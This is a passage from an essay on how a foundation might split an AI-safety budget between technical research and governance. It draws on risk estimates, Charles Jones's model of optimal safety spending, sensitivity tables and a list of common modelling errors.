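| Weak government action: *a* is 30% | 0 / 100 | 0.101 | Both |
| Weak action that money can hardly change: *a* is 30%, and governance gains are a quarter as large | 100 / 0 | 0.065 | Both |
| Strong government action: *a* is 80% | 100 / 0 | 0.174 | Both |
| Companies' own safety work adds $300 million to technical spending | 0 / 100 | 0.109 | Mainly the split |
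| Governance returns diminish more slowly | 25 / 75 | 0.115 | Mainly the split |

The 2% and 50% rows change only *f*, which cancels out of the split as *p* did in the first comparison of the two fields.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar pattern when an AI company must choose whether to take extra computing power for safety from its customers or from its research on more capable models. In the paper's main scenario, taking it from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. The point at which capabilities research becomes the better source is the same in both cases.

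In the fast takeoff, a safety method is less likely to exist, so making companies adopt one helps less. That outweighs the greater value of gaining time. Time is worth four times as much in the fast row as in the slow row, the same ratio as in the earlier example of a six-month halt. If preparations for a halt worked well enough that doubling governance spending added 3.5 points to *s* in the fast case, instead of 2, the whole grant would go to governance. A funder who expects a fast takeoff therefore needs to know whether the available governance projects would gain time.

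She should also spend sooner. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues for favouring early work because nobody knows when a risk will arrive, returns diminish, and more people will probably work on the problem later.

Weak government action can favor either governance or technical work, depending on its cause. If governments are passive because hardly anyone has explained the danger to them, campaigners can still achieve a lot, and the foundation should fund governance. If they are passive because a president will veto any law, the same money achieves little and should go to research. With *a* at 30% and the gain in time kept at one point, all the money goes to governance if doubling governance funding adds at least 2.8 points to adoption, and all of it goes to technical work if doubling adds 2 points or less.

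The estimate of existing effort matters just as much. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noticed that its author kept revising past headcounts upwards, and inferred that the current count of technical researchers might be 50–100% too low. If the uncounted researchers do the kind of work the foundation would fund, technical safety is more crowded than it looks, but they should not be counted if they work on other problems.

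The last row of the table allows for the possibility that the logarithmic law doesn't fit young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites research in which progress in young fields grew with the square root of effort, so returns fell more slowly than in mature fields. If governance is such a field, and its next dollar is worth the same as in the starting case, the foundation can spend $75 million on it before technical work becomes the better choice.

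### How much is worth spending in total

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, sets out how the total depends on the risk. Money that people spend on safety is money they can't spend on themselves, but it makes them more likely to live. At the best level of spending,

Safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

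Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. When American agencies write safety rules, they value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk of extinction, Jones gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. He intends these figures to be low.

Jones's full model starts from a 1% risk about ten years away. Half of that risk would remain however much people spent, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He then changes one assumption at a time.

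| Assumption | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Danger is 5 years away | 16.9% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

When the danger is closer, spending should be higher each year but lower in total. Spending 16.9% of GDP a year for five years adds up to less than one year's GDP, while spending 10.2% a year for twenty years adds up to about two years' GDP.

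Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. With his other starting assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending. The probability therefore affects total spending much more than it affected the foundation's split.

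The foundation's figure is for the risk of takeover, while Jones's is for the risk of extinction. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt estimated, takeover risks of 2%, 4% and 8% correspond to extinction risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Jones's model then implies spending 8.3%, 15.8% and 23.2% of GDP. The foundation's 10% would justify slightly more than 23.2% if Jones's assumptions about effectiveness hold. Jones's own 1% also includes people deliberately using AI to kill, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from misalignment alone.

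Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate even a 1% risk. Unlike Jones, they don't reduce the figure to allow for spending that fails.

No foundation can spend on this scale, so Jones's work mainly helps a foundation decide whether AI risk deserves the $100 million at all. If the grants cut takeover risk by 0.11 points, and a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, they cut each person's chance of dying by about 0.03 points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $2,800 to each American and costs about 30 cents each. If takeover risk is 2%, the reduction is worth about $560. The grants would still be worth making even if the assumed effectiveness were far too high.

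### A government's version of the decision

A government can set the policies that a foundation has to forecast. Suppose it passes a law that raises adoption from 50% to 80%. In the starting case, this lowers the risk from 10% to 7.4%, a reduction about 23 times as large as the foundation achieves with its whole budget. Each dollar of research is then worth 1.6 times as much, because developers are more likely to use the results. A government that can pass such a law should therefore do so and also raise its research budget.

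Governance work can also make companies pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI developer that sells access to other firms. In this model, audits and fines increase the developer's investment in safety without costing the government extra money, though they cut profits and might slow the use of AI. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but they need funding. Jones asks whether a tax on AI chips could pay for safety research.

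Subsidies that simply give companies more resources could backfire. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, richer firms always reach advanced AI sooner, and the size of the market they are competing for determines whether they also make it more dangerous. A government would do better to pay for safety work directly or attach conditions to the money.

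Some laws can also work only if safety research is productive enough. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that promises to cap the risk a company may run each month and to keep the cap from delaying progress by more than a year. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, an unregulated takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. A government that plans such a law has good reason to first fund experiments that measure how much a given amount of research improves safety.

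On the size of the budget, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks, even without special concern for the distant future. But the foundation's formula doesn't work for such large sums. The $310 billion is more than 200 times what the foundation's fellow funders spend, or almost eight doublings. If all of it went to research and each doubling added ten points, *s* would rise from 60% to well over 100%. Spending on that scale would have to pay for things the formula leaves out, such as compensating companies for a long delay.

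### A researcher's version

One person can't divide her work between the two fields the way a foundation divides money, and she may be much better at one kind of work than the other. Her contribution to a field is roughly the value of extra work there multiplied by how productive she would be at it.

In the sensitivity table, governance work has its largest advantage when government action is weak, where its first dollar is worth 1.6 times as much as the first dollar of technical work. Technical work has its largest advantage, about 2.5 times, when money can hardly change what governments do. A researcher who would be three times as productive in one field should therefore choose that field in every row. Someone equally good at both can follow the table, but should also consider which employer has more trouble filling its posts.

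She should also compare herself with the person who would otherwise get the job. An excellent interpretability researcher adds little by taking a post from someone almost as good, while a competent engineer may add a lot to a team of lawyers drafting a testing rule with no engineer. Retraining also takes time. If automated AI research arrives in 2027, a technical researcher who spends two years on a law degree will miss the period she was preparing for.

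### Common errors

| Error | Effect on the total | Effect on the split |
|---|---|---|
| Using the risk from all AI as the risk from misalignment | Too high | None by itself, but too much governance if only governance gets credit for preventing misuse |
| Counting government action twice | Too low | Too much technical work |
| Treating a survey's median as certain | Usually too low | Too extreme |
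| Ignoring work that serves both fields | Too low | Too little for the field that does the shared work |
| Choosing inputs to fit a preferred answer | Either way | Towards the chooser's own field |

Double counting is easy because most forecasters have already allowed for some government response. Suppose their 10% estimate includes an even chance that governments will halve the risk. The risk without any response is then about 13%. A funder who reduces the 10% again for the same response gets 7.5%. If she also raises *a* because of a law already included in her original figure, she will give too much to research.

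Using the median risk estimate usually makes the total budget too low, because the benefit of safety work depends on the average risk. Treating the other inputs as certain can make the total too high. Jones's central assumptions gave 15.8% of GDP, almost twice the average across his random runs. Certainty can also distort the split between technical and governance work. A funder who is certain that government action will be weak puts all her money on one side when she could have hedged.

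In the example, the allocation depends heavily on how each field's work helps the other. If the foundation left out the time that governance can win for researchers, it would give the whole $100 million to technical work. If it included that time, and also assumed that technical research makes safety methods cheaper, so that each doubling adds one point to adoption, it would give technical work $88 million.

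A small change in one input can produce whichever answer the foundation prefers. Technical work gets everything if the foundation assumes that doubling governance spending raises adoption by 3 points instead of 4, and governance gets everything if it assumes 5. Both values are as defensible as 4. One safeguard is to write down the inputs before calculating anything, then ask someone who works in the other field to supply their own. If the two sets give opposite answers, the foundation has found the assumption it should investigate before it makes large grants.

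### The objection that such numbers give false precision

This complaint applies to some published figures. On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, charbel raphael listed a probability and a takeover risk for each of Greenblatt's original five plans, and the products add up to 38.15%. The last two digits are meaningless because every input is a rounded guess. The writer also doubted the 13% risk under plan B, since China might be too close behind for the United States to spend years on safety, and asked Claude for a better estimate, which was about 27%, with a range from 15% to 45%. Using 27% adds only 1.4 points to the total, because plan B has only a 10% chance of happening. The same doubt about China would matter more under plans C and D, which are more likely.

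The foundation's $49 million figure is no better supported. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a given amount of safety research provides, and the gains from governance spending are equally uncertain. If doubling technical spending could plausibly add either 5 or 20 points to *s*, the best split is all governance at 5 points and all technical work at 20.

But a funder who refuses to calculate still relies on guesses. A foundation that gives 80% to technical work by instinct is acting as if doubling governance spending added about 3.6 points to adoption instead of 4. That difference is too small to detect, so it isn't worth arguing over whether the right share in the starting case is 50% or 80%. Knowing which errors would do the most damage is much more useful. An even split achieves at least 72% of the best possible result in every row of the sensitivity table, while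 giving everything to technical work achieves as little as 64%, and giving everything to governance as little as 39%.

The foundation should therefore report its answer as "about half" and depart from it only with good evidence that one field is much better. Jones is similarly cautious about the precision of his own results. He told Gilson, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," but he is confident that it is far above current spending.

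The objection is strongest when a calculation discourages people from looking at actual projects. The table groups all work into two categories, governance and technical, but an excellent grant in the less favoured field can easily beat a mediocre one in the more favoured field. A foundation should use the split to decide where its staff look for projects, and let them move money between the fields when they find something exceptional.

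### When to calculate again

Other funders' decisions can change the best allocation within weeks. The foundation's whole budget should go to governance if other funders added about $135 million to technical work alone, and to technical work if they added $80 million to governance alone. Coefficient Giving committed more than either sum in August 2026. The foundation should therefore check what others have funded before each round of grants, and pay out its money in instalments.

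The clearest reasons to revise *a* are a binding law, a court ruling that leaves internal testing outside the EU's AI Act, and a leading company's decision to abandon its safety framework. The foundation should also ask whether the event changes what further campaigning could achieve, since the two rows for weak government action have opposite answers.

The value of *s* should change with new evidence about alignment, such as a method that keeps working on much more capable models or the discovery that a trusted test misses hidden aims. Evidence that AI systems are doing most of a company's research should prompt a new estimate of takeoff speed and of whether the projects already funded will finish in time.

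A new survey or a famous researcher's new p(doom) is a reason to recalculate the total, but not the split between technical safety and governance, unless it comes with new evidence about the safety method, its adoption or the time available.
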